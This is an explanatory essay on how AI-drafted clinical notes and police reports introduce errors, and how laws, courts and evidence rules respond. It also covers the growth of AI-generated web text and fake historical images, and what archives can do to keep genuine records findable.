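In ordinary conversations, omissions are the more common fault. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* compared six products for family doctors and found omissions in all of them, but no errors in names or numbers. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* drew a similar conclusion from the wider research, although its own safety data came from doctors who checked random notes themselves.

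In a more exacting task, the pattern reversed and errors outnumbered omissions. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* tested software that used video as well as audio while people acted out medication histories. Of 2,160 items of information, the software got 36 wrong and left out 10. It recorded a dose of 145 mg as 160 mg, and an allergy to prawns as no known allergies. A plausible wrong dose is harder for a later reader to notice than a gap, because nothing in the note shows that it is wrong.

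Some errors start before the software is involved. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* tested two scribes on simulated appointments containing 20 interpreter mistakes. One scribe repeated 11 of them in its notes and the other repeated 12. The first scribe repeated 8 of the 10 mistakes in interpreting the patient, and the second repeated all 10. They repeated only 3 and 2 of the 10 mistakes in interpreting the clinician, probably because the recording also contained the clinician's own words in the language of the note. Keeping the audio would let a second interpreter check what the patient said.

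None of this shows that AI notes are worse than the ones they replace. *Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds* points out that doctors' own intensive-care notes also often omit things. A fair test would compare a reviewed AI draft with a note a busy doctor typed from memory. But one AI product may write notes for thousands of doctors, so a single fault can produce the same error in many clinics. A historian could easily mistake the matching notes for independent evidence.

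### How software drafts a police report

Police reports have higher stakes because prosecutors use them to decide whom to charge. A widely discussed product for writing them is Draft One, from the body-camera maker Axon. According to the *Draft One User Guide* (2026), when an officer stops recording, the camera uploads the audio and software transcribes it. Five minutes later, she can request a draft. She enters the type of incident, the severity of the charge and whether she made an arrest, then chooses a length. The program suggests details she might add, and she can type or dictate notes for it to include.

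The draft has bracketed gaps where the audio lacked information, and she must fill them in. Departments can also set the program to insert obvious errors that she has to remove, or require her to change a minimum amount of text. Finally, she types her name under a statement that she has reviewed the report and believes it matches her recollection.

Because the program works from a transcript, it misses whatever nobody said aloud. Axon therefore advises officers to narrate events as they happen and to repeat what people tell them. This probably improves the draft, but it also adds the officer's account to the recording. If an officer says "he's reaching for his waistband," the phrase will be in the audio, the transcript and the report. These count as one source because all three repeat the same officer's words. Checking whether the man reached for his waistband requires the video or another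 witness.

The program can also pick up speech that has nothing to do with the incident. In December 2025, an AI program gave police in Heber City, Utah, a draft saying that an officer had turned into a frog, after it picked up the Disney film *The Princess and the Frog* playing nearby, according to Axios' *How AI turned a Utah police officer into a frog* (2026). That error was obvious, but dialogue from a crime drama could have produced a believable one.

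### Whether officers catch the mistakes

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University tested three kinds of AI on police reports in 2025. In one assault case, the input stated that nobody had taken the victim to a medical facility and gave no reason. The AI report said that the victim had refused to go. A defence lawyer could use that sentence to argue that the injuries were minor.

The researchers also gave experienced officers reports containing planted inventions, omissions and events in the wrong order. The officers missed many of them, including a false statement that a suspect was holding a knife. The Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement*, which describes the project, cautions that this was a university exercise and that the officers had no training in editing AI text. From its description, they also appear not to have been at the incidents, so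 officers checking their own reports might do better. But Axon's planted errors are obvious by design, and an officer who removes them all may still miss a subtle error.

Reading an AI-drafted report can also change the memory an officer relies on when she signs it. In *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*, Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026) had 432 people read an accurate summary of a domestic-violence incident, then tested the effect of an AI-generated report a day later. Errors in the report distorted what people remembered, and actively reviewing the report only partly protected them. The participants had only read about the incident, so the effect may be smaller for an officer who was there. But officers usually reread their reports before testifying, sometimes years later, and by then the report may be most of what they remember.

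Careful review takes up time that departments hope to save. According to the Federation's memo, the most rigorous study to date found no reduction in the time officers spent. A department that reports very large time savings may be doing less checking.

### What disappears with the draft

Suppose a signed police report says that a suspect "made a threatening gesture." The digital rights group EFF asks whether the officer added that phrase from memory or the AI program guessed it from the audio. If the department deleted the draft, the only way to find out is to ask the officer, who may not remember or may prefer to blame the software.

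EFF's investigation in July 2025 found that Draft One kept no drafts. An Axon product manager had said this was by design because "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches." Another Axon representative compared the program to a word processor, since nobody expects officers to save every version they type. The comparison is weak because an officer's changes to a machine's draft, unlike changes to her own writing, are some of the only evidence that she checked it. A jury might want to know if she left a 600-word draft unchanged.

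Axon's guide of May 2026 lists a report on the retention of original AI drafts, so departments evidently can now keep them. The guide also says that the notes officers type or dictate for the program "are not stored," although the audit trail shows whether they provided any. If the gesture appears in the draft but not in the audio, a reader may therefore be unable to tell whether the officer entered it or the program invented it.

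### SB 524 and other laws

California's Senate Bill 524 took effect in January 2026. Under section 13663 of the state's Penal Code, a police report written wholly or partly with AI must list each program used and state prominently that AI was used. The officer must sign the report to verify that the facts are true. The agency must keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the report, along with an audit trail that identifies who used the AI and which footage the AI drew on.

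This is a large improvement for later readers, but the text has several gaps. The agency has to identify the footage, but the section itself doesn't require anyone to keep it. It also doesn't require a record of the program's version or of each edit, although the Federation of American Scientists describes the audit trail as covering later changes. If an officer asks for a longer version before she starts editing, the draft the law protects may not be the one she worked from. The definition covers programs that analyse camera footage or a dictated report, so an officer who types notes into an ordinary chatbot could argue that the law does not apply.

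The section also provides that a draft is not an officer's statement. That is fair to officers, who did not write it, but it probably makes it harder for a defence lawyer to confront an officer with the draft as the officer's own earlier words.

EFF reports that Utah's SB 180 requires a disclaimer and a certification that the officer checked the report, but California went further. Readers who have a disclaimer but no draft can't tell which sentences to be careful about. CNA (2026), a research organisation, counts Texas and Colorado alongside Utah and California as early adopters of AI rules that affect the police.

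### Prosecutors and an Arizona court

Prosecutors disagree about whether to accept police reports written with AI help. The office in King County, Washington, refuses any such narrative. Its memo describes an otherwise excellent report that mentioned "an officer who was not even at the scene," and warns that an officer who swears to such a report will be certifying something false. A small but growing number of Michigan departments use AI, and Wayne County's prosecutor has urged caution, according to *Michigan officers turn to AI for police reports* (Jones, 2026).

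On October 29, 2026, a state trooper arrested a driver who was allegedly doing 100 miles per hour, smelled of alcohol and had open containers in the car. A note at the end of the arrest report said that Truleo, an AI program, had helped to write it and that the content reflected the officer's own observations. In a Phoenix court, Commissioner Daniel Fenzel said he was "unable to meaningfully weigh" whether AI had written the factual allegations. He found no probable cause and released the driver, but left open the possibility of the case continuing (ABC News, *DUI suspect released after officer used AI in arrest report*, 2026). The driver then missed his trial date, according to *Judge releases DUI suspect after reading AI-assisted police report disclosure* (Henderson, 2026).

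The same facts in the trooper's own words would very likely have been enough, and department policy required him to check the draft against the footage. But at this stage a judge often has only the written report and no witness to question. Fenzel could not tell whether the trooper had smelled alcohol or the software had added a phrase that it tends to put in drink-driving reports.

He was more measured two weeks later, in a domestic-violence case from the town of Gilbert in which the officer had used Draft One. He rejected the most serious charge because the narrative described no threats. He found probable cause for the lesser charges but gave the report limited weight because it contained little information about how much the AI had contributed (Focal News' *Maricopa County Attorney's Office Issues AI Disclosure Guidance* (2026)).

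Between the two arrests, the county's prosecutors had emailed police a template for disclosing AI use. Grigg (2026) obtained the email and describes it in *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives*. The template states that the officer used AI "solely as an administrative writing aid" for matters such as grammar and organisation, and that all the facts came from the officer's investigation. This would be accurate if an officer had a program tidy up her own account, but misleading for a Draft One report, because the program selects what to include from the audio. Readers also cannot use standard wording to answer Fenzel's question about a particular sentence, although they often could with the draft.

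Disclosure rules can also encourage people to hide their use of AI. The suspect went free after the trooper disclosed it, while an officer who secretly used a chatbot might have had no trouble. A judge can reduce that incentive by asking for the draft or the officer's testimony before rejecting a report.

### Business records and hearsay

At trial, an AI summary may face a hearsay objection. The business-records exception, Rule 803(6), covers routine records made promptly by "someone with knowledge" or from information such a person supplied. The opponent can still defeat the exception by showing that the source of the information or the method of making the record was untrustworthy.

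Suppose a supplier sues a shop over a price increase, and the supplier's AI notetaker's summary of a video call records that the shop's buyer agreed to it. The supplier has a good argument for admitting the summary as evidence. The software summarises every call within minutes, staff rely on the summaries, and the people on the call knew what they were saying. The summary was also not prepared for a lawsuit, unlike the railway accident report that the US Supreme Court excluded from evidence in *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943).

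The shop would answer that the program chose the words, even though the speakers had the knowledge. If the buyer said "we could probably live with that," then "agreed" is an interpretation, and nobody with knowledge made it. The shop could also cite the product's error rates as a reason to distrust the method.

If nobody reviewed the summary, the supplier might not need the exception. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), a federal appeals court held that a marker Google Earth had placed automatically on a map was not hearsay, because no person had made the statement. By that reasoning, the supplier could be better off showing that no person reviewed or edited the text. Bellin's proposal to treat AI statements as hearsay would prevent that result. The supplier would still have to authenticate the summary and address the hearsay question for the buyer's own words, which are admissible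 against the shop as its own statement if the buyer had authority to speak for it.

The case for the exception is stronger if a sales manager who was on the call corrected and approved the summary that afternoon. She is a person with knowledge, and the other side can question her about the word "agreed." An unreviewed summary fits the rule badly, and even if a judge admits one, it deserves much less weight than the recording.

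Rule 803(8) generally stops prosecutors from using an officer's written observations in a police report against a criminal defendant in place of testimony. AI-written police reports therefore mainly affect decisions made before trial, such as those about charges, bail and plea deals. The Arizona rulings don't settle how the business-records exception applies, because courts can rely on hearsay when they decide probable cause.

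### The Horizon cases

British courts have convicted people on faulty computer records that they presumed were correct. Horizon, the Post Office accounting system built by Fujitsu, showed non-existent shortfalls at branches run by sub-postmasters, and prosecutors treated these as missing money. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 sub-postmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting on Horizon evidence, compared with about 90 convictions in the previous 11 years, according to Mayer Brown (2025). Parliament quashed convictions en masse in May 2024.

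Section 69 of a 1984 Act required anyone who relied on a computer record to show that the computer was working properly. Parliament repealed the section in 1999, and courts in England and Wales have since presumed that a computer was working unless there is evidence to the contrary. If a defendant can show that the software may have been faulty, the other side has to prove that it wasn't (EWI's *Call for evidence use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*). That was hard for a sub-postmaster to show, because she had only her own figures, while Fujitsu and the Post Office held the information about Horizon's faults. PROBabLE Futures (2025), a university research project, told the government that defendants had been unable to rebut the presumption. It wants prosecutors and developers to have to prove reliability instead.

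The presumption does save effort. Without it, a prosecutor might need an engineer to vouch for every phone bill and email server, even when nobody doubts them.

The presumption that a computer was working properly fits generative AI even worse than it fitted Horizon. Horizon's false shortfalls were malfunctions, so an expert with access could in principle find the fault. A language model that invents a sentence may be running exactly as its developers built it, so proof that it was working properly would be almost no evidence that the sentence is true. A more useful rule would depend on how often that version of the model makes such mistakes on similar recordings, and whether anyone checked this output against the source.

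In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice published *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, which asked for views on reforming the presumption that computers work correctly. The UK government's announcement, *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated*, said that Horizon had proved the presumption flawed. The ministry wanted any change to cover evidence that software generates, including AI output, but not what a device merely records. That distinction is sensible for police work because it would separate body-camera footage from a report that AI wrote about it. The consultation closed in April 2025. In September 2026 the government's website still listed it as a closed call for evidence, the label it uses before publishing an outcome.

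### What makes the record testable later

*From Weapons to Events* lists what someone needs in order to contest an AI-generated claim about police footage. They need to know that AI generated the claim, and they need the footage, the interval the claim refers to, and the model's version, output log and error rates. The police hold nearly all of this. Defendants see it only if the police disclose it, and historians will have even less power to demand it.

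Each item answers a different doubt. If a signed report says that a suspect raised his fist, a reader in 2050 could check the sentence as follows:

| What survives with the report | What the reader can find out |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | That the officer vouched for the sentence |
| The AI's draft | Whether the sentence was there before the officer edited it |
| The officer's notes to the program | Whether she supplied the detail or the program added it |
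| A dated history of edits | Who changed the wording, and how soon after the event |
| The system's version and test results | How often it invented details of this kind |
| The video | Whether he raised his fist, if the camera was facing him |

Agencies are more likely to delete video than drafts, notes and edits because it costs much more to keep, but video is the only item in the table that can show the fist. An agency that can afford to keep only part of the footage should at least keep the passages that the report relies on, with a few minutes on either side so that a reader can see what the report left out.

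## Whether genuine records will be kept and found among synthetic ones

A historian can check an AI-written report against its source only if somebody kept the source and she can find it. As AI text and pictures accumulate online, keeping sources and finding them both become harder.

### How much online text AI has written

In August 2026, about 24% of web pages contained text that AI had written or edited, according to *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026). The study sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that regularly scans the web. The share was close to zero before 2022 and has risen by about eight percentage points a year since January 2025.

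The researchers corrected for their detectors' mistakes. Hardly anyone published AI text before 2022, so they treated every flag on an older page as a false alarm. Their main detector, Open Pangram, wrongly flagged 4.5% of older English-only pages. To measure how much AI text it missed, they tested it on collections of known AI text. It caught 72% of the English samples in one of these collections.

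The corrected estimate depends heavily on the detection rate. A simplified version of the correction subtracts the false-alarm rate from the share of pages flagged, then divides by the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate. If the detector flags 25% of pages, with a false-alarm rate of 4.5% and a detection rate of 72%, the result is 20.5 ÷ 67.5, or about 30%. If the detector really catches 90% of AI text, the same flags imply only 24%. The estimate that 17% of non-English pages contain AI text is less certain, because the detector caught just 36% of the non-English samples, which came from 2023-era models. If it does better on newer text, that estimate is too high.

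Other teams measured different things. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center essay, reports the uncorrected share of English pages that Open Pangram flagged. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) covers only new websites in the Internet Archive. *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (Axios, 2026) reports the marketing agency Graphite's analysis of new articles.

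| Source | What it counted | AI share |
|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | All pages, August 2026 | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | English-only pages, August 2026 | 33% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages, July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | Dated English pages published since ChatGPT's release | 35% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English-language websites, mid-2025 | 35% |
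| Graphite, in Axios | New English articles, early 2025 to March 2026 | About 50%, mostly AI text |

The figures of 33% and 10% are hard to reconcile, since both teams ran Open Pangram on English pages from Common Crawl. Correcting Pew's figure for 1% false alarms and a 72% detection rate would raise it only from 10% to about 13%, so much of the gap must come from other choices. Pew scored all the text on a page and set its own threshold for a flag, while Visokay and colleagues scored only the main text and left out pages with little of it. The margin of error Visokay and colleagues give, from 22.9% to 24.4%, therefore greatly understates the real uncertainty.

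All four teams also used some version of Pangram, so their results share its weaknesses. The commercial version probably raises few false alarms, as it flagged only two of 20,100 pages from before 2022, but Pew Research Center's methodology for *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* warns against treating single-page results as definitive. It also notes that only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date, so the 35% figure describes an unusual minority of the web.

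Visokay and colleagues found AI text on 5.8% of .gov pages and 29.5% of .com pages. It was most common on sites with the fewest important incoming links. Local historians depend on such sites, which include those of small businesses, clubs and at least one city council.

AI-written text may still be accurate, and Dolezal and colleagues found no significant rise in factual errors as the share of such text grew. The greater danger for a researcher is mistaking repetition for corroboration. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) found that about 16% of the readable sources cited by AI search engines were AI-generated. Someone who checks a chatbot's answer against its source may therefore be comparing one program's output with another's.

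### How many pictures AI has made

Estimates for pictures cover only particular platforms. Almost half of the images on the stock-image marketplace Adobe Stock were AI-generated by May 2025, according to PetaPixel's *Almost Half of the Images on Adobe Stock Are AI-Generated* (2025). Contributors had uploaded more than 300 million of these AI images in three years. *Synthetic Politics* (2025) classified about 12% of images in election posts on X as AI-generated, compared with 1% of texts.

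For *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues, 2025), researchers checked by hand the top 30 search results for 13 hashtags, including #history, in three European countries. About a quarter of the TikTok results contained AI imagery, and only around half of those had a label. The share of results with AI imagery was far lower on Instagram. The hashtags covered popular and political subjects, so the result is weak evidence about TikTok as a whole, but a curious teenager might search for such subjects.

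*The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026) tracked the notes that X users attach to misleading posts and found that genuine but miscaptioned images and videos remained the largest category, though AI-made ones were rising steadily.

### Invented pictures of the past

According to AFP's *Holocaust AI fakes spark alarm* (2025), a Facebook post that year used an AI-generated picture of a curly-haired girl on a tricycle to portray an invented Auschwitz victim, named as Hannelore Kaufmann, a 13-year-old from Berlin. Researchers told AFP that content creators, often in South Asia, produce such posts for money.

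Posts that are partly true are harder to catch. PetaPixel's *Auschwitz Museum Asks Facebook Page to Stop Making AI Pictures* (2025) describes a page that copied real victims' names, dates and biographies from the Auschwitz Memorial and added invented faces. A reader who looks up one of these victims, a Dutch Jewish woman named Helena Waterman-de Jong, will find that the details match and may conclude that the face is hers too. Meta told the Memorial that the content did not violate its policies, according to Jewish News' *Disgust at fake AI Holocaust victim images on social media*. Summers' *Australian Holocaust survivors turned into AI clickbait* reports that by August 2026 spammers were also posting fake photographs of Australian survivors.

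Some fakes contradict the real photographs. AAP's *Fears history is being rewritten with AI technology* describes a picture, captioned as the liberation of Auschwitz, in which the prisoners are well clothed and well fed. The page that posted it also depicted Nancy Green, a former slave who became the face of Aunt Jemima pancakes, as a white woman.

*AI-Slop schreibt Geschichte* (Possin, 2026) analysed 100 fake posts about concentration camps, mainly Neuengamme near Hamburg. Facebook had labelled 34% of the posts as AI-generated, but only 16% of the videos. Most of the posts told hopeful stories of liberation and solidarity. The videos tended to look like feature films, but the still pictures usually imitated historical photographs, so the stills are more likely to end up in a school project or a book.

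Search engines can put a fake above the original. In September 2023, Google's first result for "tank man" was an AI-generated selfie of the unidentified protester who faced a column of tanks near Tiananmen Square in 1989. 404 Media said the image did not appear to be deliberate misinformation, and Google removed it from the search feature where it had appeared. PetaPixel's *AI Image of Tiananmen Square's Tank Man Rises to the Top* (2023) lists similar results for the painters Johannes Vermeer and Edward Hopper.

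None of these fakes destroyed a genuine record. *The Mnemonic Paradox* (Makhortykh, 2026) points out that more high-quality information about the Holocaust is available than ever, but that it is hard to get to audiences. The record of a well-documented event can therefore withstand many fakes, because anyone who doubts a picture can check with an archive. A village festival or a local strike may have no such archive, and a few invented photographs could outnumber the real ones.

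On January 13, 2026, German memorials and archives published an open letter, *Consistent Action Against AI-generated Holocaust Distortions on Social Media Platforms* (Stiftung Hamburger Gedenkstätten und Lernorte, 2026). They asked platforms to look for such content without waiting for complaints, stop it from earning money, label all AI content and remove whatever breaks the labelling rule. Germany's government joined the demand, according to CTV News. Stopping the income is the most promising request, since many of the people who post this content do so for money. Future historians will need examples of the fakes to recognise copies and to study what people saw, but the letter does not discuss how removal would affect this. Memorials could keep a labelled sample, much as Possin did.

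The letter also says that users increasingly question authentic documents. It gives no measurements, but this doubt would be the most lasting harm if the claim is true.

### False references and altered documentaries

AI chatbots also cite archival documents that do not exist, as the International Committee of the Red Cross warned researchers in December 2025. An archivist cannot easily prove that a document never existed, so a request for an invented document can take longer to answer than a request for a real one.

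Invented references can also enter scholarship. Google Scholar creates entries for works it has found only in other people's bibliographies. If several authors copy the same invented reference, the nonexistent article can gain an entry and a citation count, which make it look established. A reader who checks only that the title appears in a catalogue, without insisting on seeing the article itself, will miss the problem.

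Documentaries carry a similar risk because later filmmakers reuse their footage. In 2024, viewers noticed distorted hands and objects in photographs of a convicted woman in the Netflix film *What Jennifer Did*. A producer said the pictures of her were real and that the filmmakers had altered the backgrounds to protect a source. That may be a good reason, but they did not disclose the changes in the film.

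The Archival Producers Alliance, whose members find historical material for documentaries, published guidelines that year. It asks filmmakers to tell audiences when they use generative AI and to log what they made with it and how. The alliance also leads the Trust in Archives Initiative, which has released tools for the ethical use of AI with archives, according to the University of Reading. A production log would let later researchers tell real footage from invented scenes, if the log stays with the film. The guidelines are voluntary, so some films may have no log.

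### Choosing what to keep

Archivists select which records to keep, a process they call appraisal. The US National Archives permanently keeps only about 1% to 3% of the records the federal government creates. Archivists traditionally ask what a group of records shows about how an office worked and about people and events. Because nobody can read millions of emails, the National Archives introduced a shortcut called Capstone in 2013. It lets agencies keep senior officials' email permanently and delete most other staff's email after some years.

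Capstone handles large volumes well because it selects what to keep by a person's role. It works less well if a junior employee settled a question in an exchange with a chatbot and the senior official only forwarded the result, because the archive would then have the decision without the reasoning.

AI tools also make it easy to produce many versions of the same record. If nine members of a planning committee each use a different AI notetaker, the city ends up with nine differently worded summaries of one meeting. Software that removes exact duplicates will keep all nine, because their hashes differ. Software that groups similar texts can find them, and an archivist might then keep only a typical one. But suppose one summary wrongly said that the traffic survey had arrived, and the member who used it relied on that when she voted. That summary would be the most useful of the nine, because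 it would help explain her vote.

Archivists also lose some clues they used to rely on. A long memo used to suggest that somebody cared about a subject, and 3,000 identical objections to a building showed that a campaign had organised them. AI can write the long memo in seconds and word each objection differently. Archivists have to look for other signs of human decisions, such as approvals, votes, payments and edits. Records of these take up little space, so an archive could keep them all and keep only a sample of the rest.

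### Records that archives cannot collect

Archives can't appraise records they never receive, and some publishers now shut out archives as well as AI companies, because AI companies can copy a website from a public archive without asking the publisher. In August 2025 Reddit said it would limit the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine to Reddit's home page because AI companies had taken users' posts from archived copies. In January 2026 Nieman Lab, which reports on journalism, counted 241 news sites that had instructions barring at least one of the Internet Archive's crawlers. Most of these sites belonged to a single newspaper chain.

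If publishers of human writing block crawlers more often than AI content farms do, the archived web will become more synthetic than the web itself. If 2,400 of 10,000 pages contain AI text, and only the owners of a third of the other pages block the archive, pages with AI text will make up 32% of what it collects instead of 24%. The same bias could inflate estimates of how much of the web contains AI text when they rely on Common Crawl.

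National libraries offer a partial solution. Since 2013 British law has let the British Library and five other libraries copy UK websites. The public can read most of these copies only in the libraries' reading rooms. AI companies cannot harvest them, so publishers have less reason to object. But a cyberattack in October 2023 took the UK Web Archive offline for a long time.

Chat logs can disappear much sooner. OpenAI normally erases a ChatGPT conversation within 30 days after a user deletes it. In May 2025 an American court ordered the company to preserve such logs for a copyright lawsuit, but that duty ended in September. Reporters could obtain the Kingsland city manager's prompts only because the logs still existed.

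Some institutions prefer not to make a recording. In 2026 two bipartisan bills to allow cameras in federal courtrooms advanced in Congress. Law360's *Judiciary Cites AI Deepfakes In Opposing Courtroom Cameras* reports that the judiciary's policymaking body opposed them, citing the danger of deepfakes. Footage would give forgers the faces and voices of judges and witnesses, which is a fair concern, especially for a frightened witness. But forgers can already invent a courtroom scene, and an official video would be the best way to expose the fake. A transcript can disprove invented words but not an invented outburst or gesture. Courts could film hearings and seal the video until someone needs it, which would preserve the evidence without supplying forgers.

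### Ways to keep genuine records findable

The simplest proposal is to preserve collections that date from before generative AI. The programmer John Graham-Cumming lists such collections on a website named after low-background steel, which was made before nuclear tests contaminated the air and is still needed for sensitive instruments. Visokay and colleagues used old web pages in the same way, to measure false alarms. If a photograph dated 1945 appears in a library's 2015 backup, today's generators did not make it. The collection may still contain older forgeries, and it cannot help with events after about 2022. Relying on such collections also puts newly discovered material at a disadvantage. A family that finds wartime photographs in an attic in 2030 will have no earlier dated copy, so the original prints and negatives become much more important.

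Labels help with newer material. The German memorials want them on platforms, and Murray and Sternfeld want archives to describe how AI contributed to a record. But partial labelling can mislead. Suppose a feed contains 100 genuine pictures and 100 fakes, and the platform labels 34 of the fakes, the rate that Possin found. Of the 166 unlabelled pictures, 66 are fake, so a viewer who takes a missing label as a sign of authenticity would be wrong about 40% of the time. A catalogue can avoid this by having an "unknown" category as well as "AI-generated" and "not AI-generated."

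Some picture agencies keep synthetic images out of their collections. Getty Images has refused AI-generated submissions since 2022, and it does not add the output of its own generator to its library. Exclusion suits an agency that sells news photographs, although it relies on contributors to be honest and on staff to classify pictures that are partly AI-made, such as Congressman Khanna's family photo. It suits archives poorly, because separating an AI draft from the minutes that a clerk made from it would break the connection that lets a reader compare them. An archive can keep both together and clearly mark the draft as AI-generated.

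The remaining proposal is a legal duty to keep source material, such as California's requirement that police keep the first AI draft of a report. Such a duty can make officials keep records they would rather lose, which labels and reference collections cannot do. But it applies only to the organisations that the law names, and it gives them a reason to record less. A duty to create records could counter this. British Columbia has had one for important government decisions since 2019, after an investigation found that officials had been deleting emails to avoid disclosure. Under such a law, a council that switched off its recorder would still have to write down what it decided and why.
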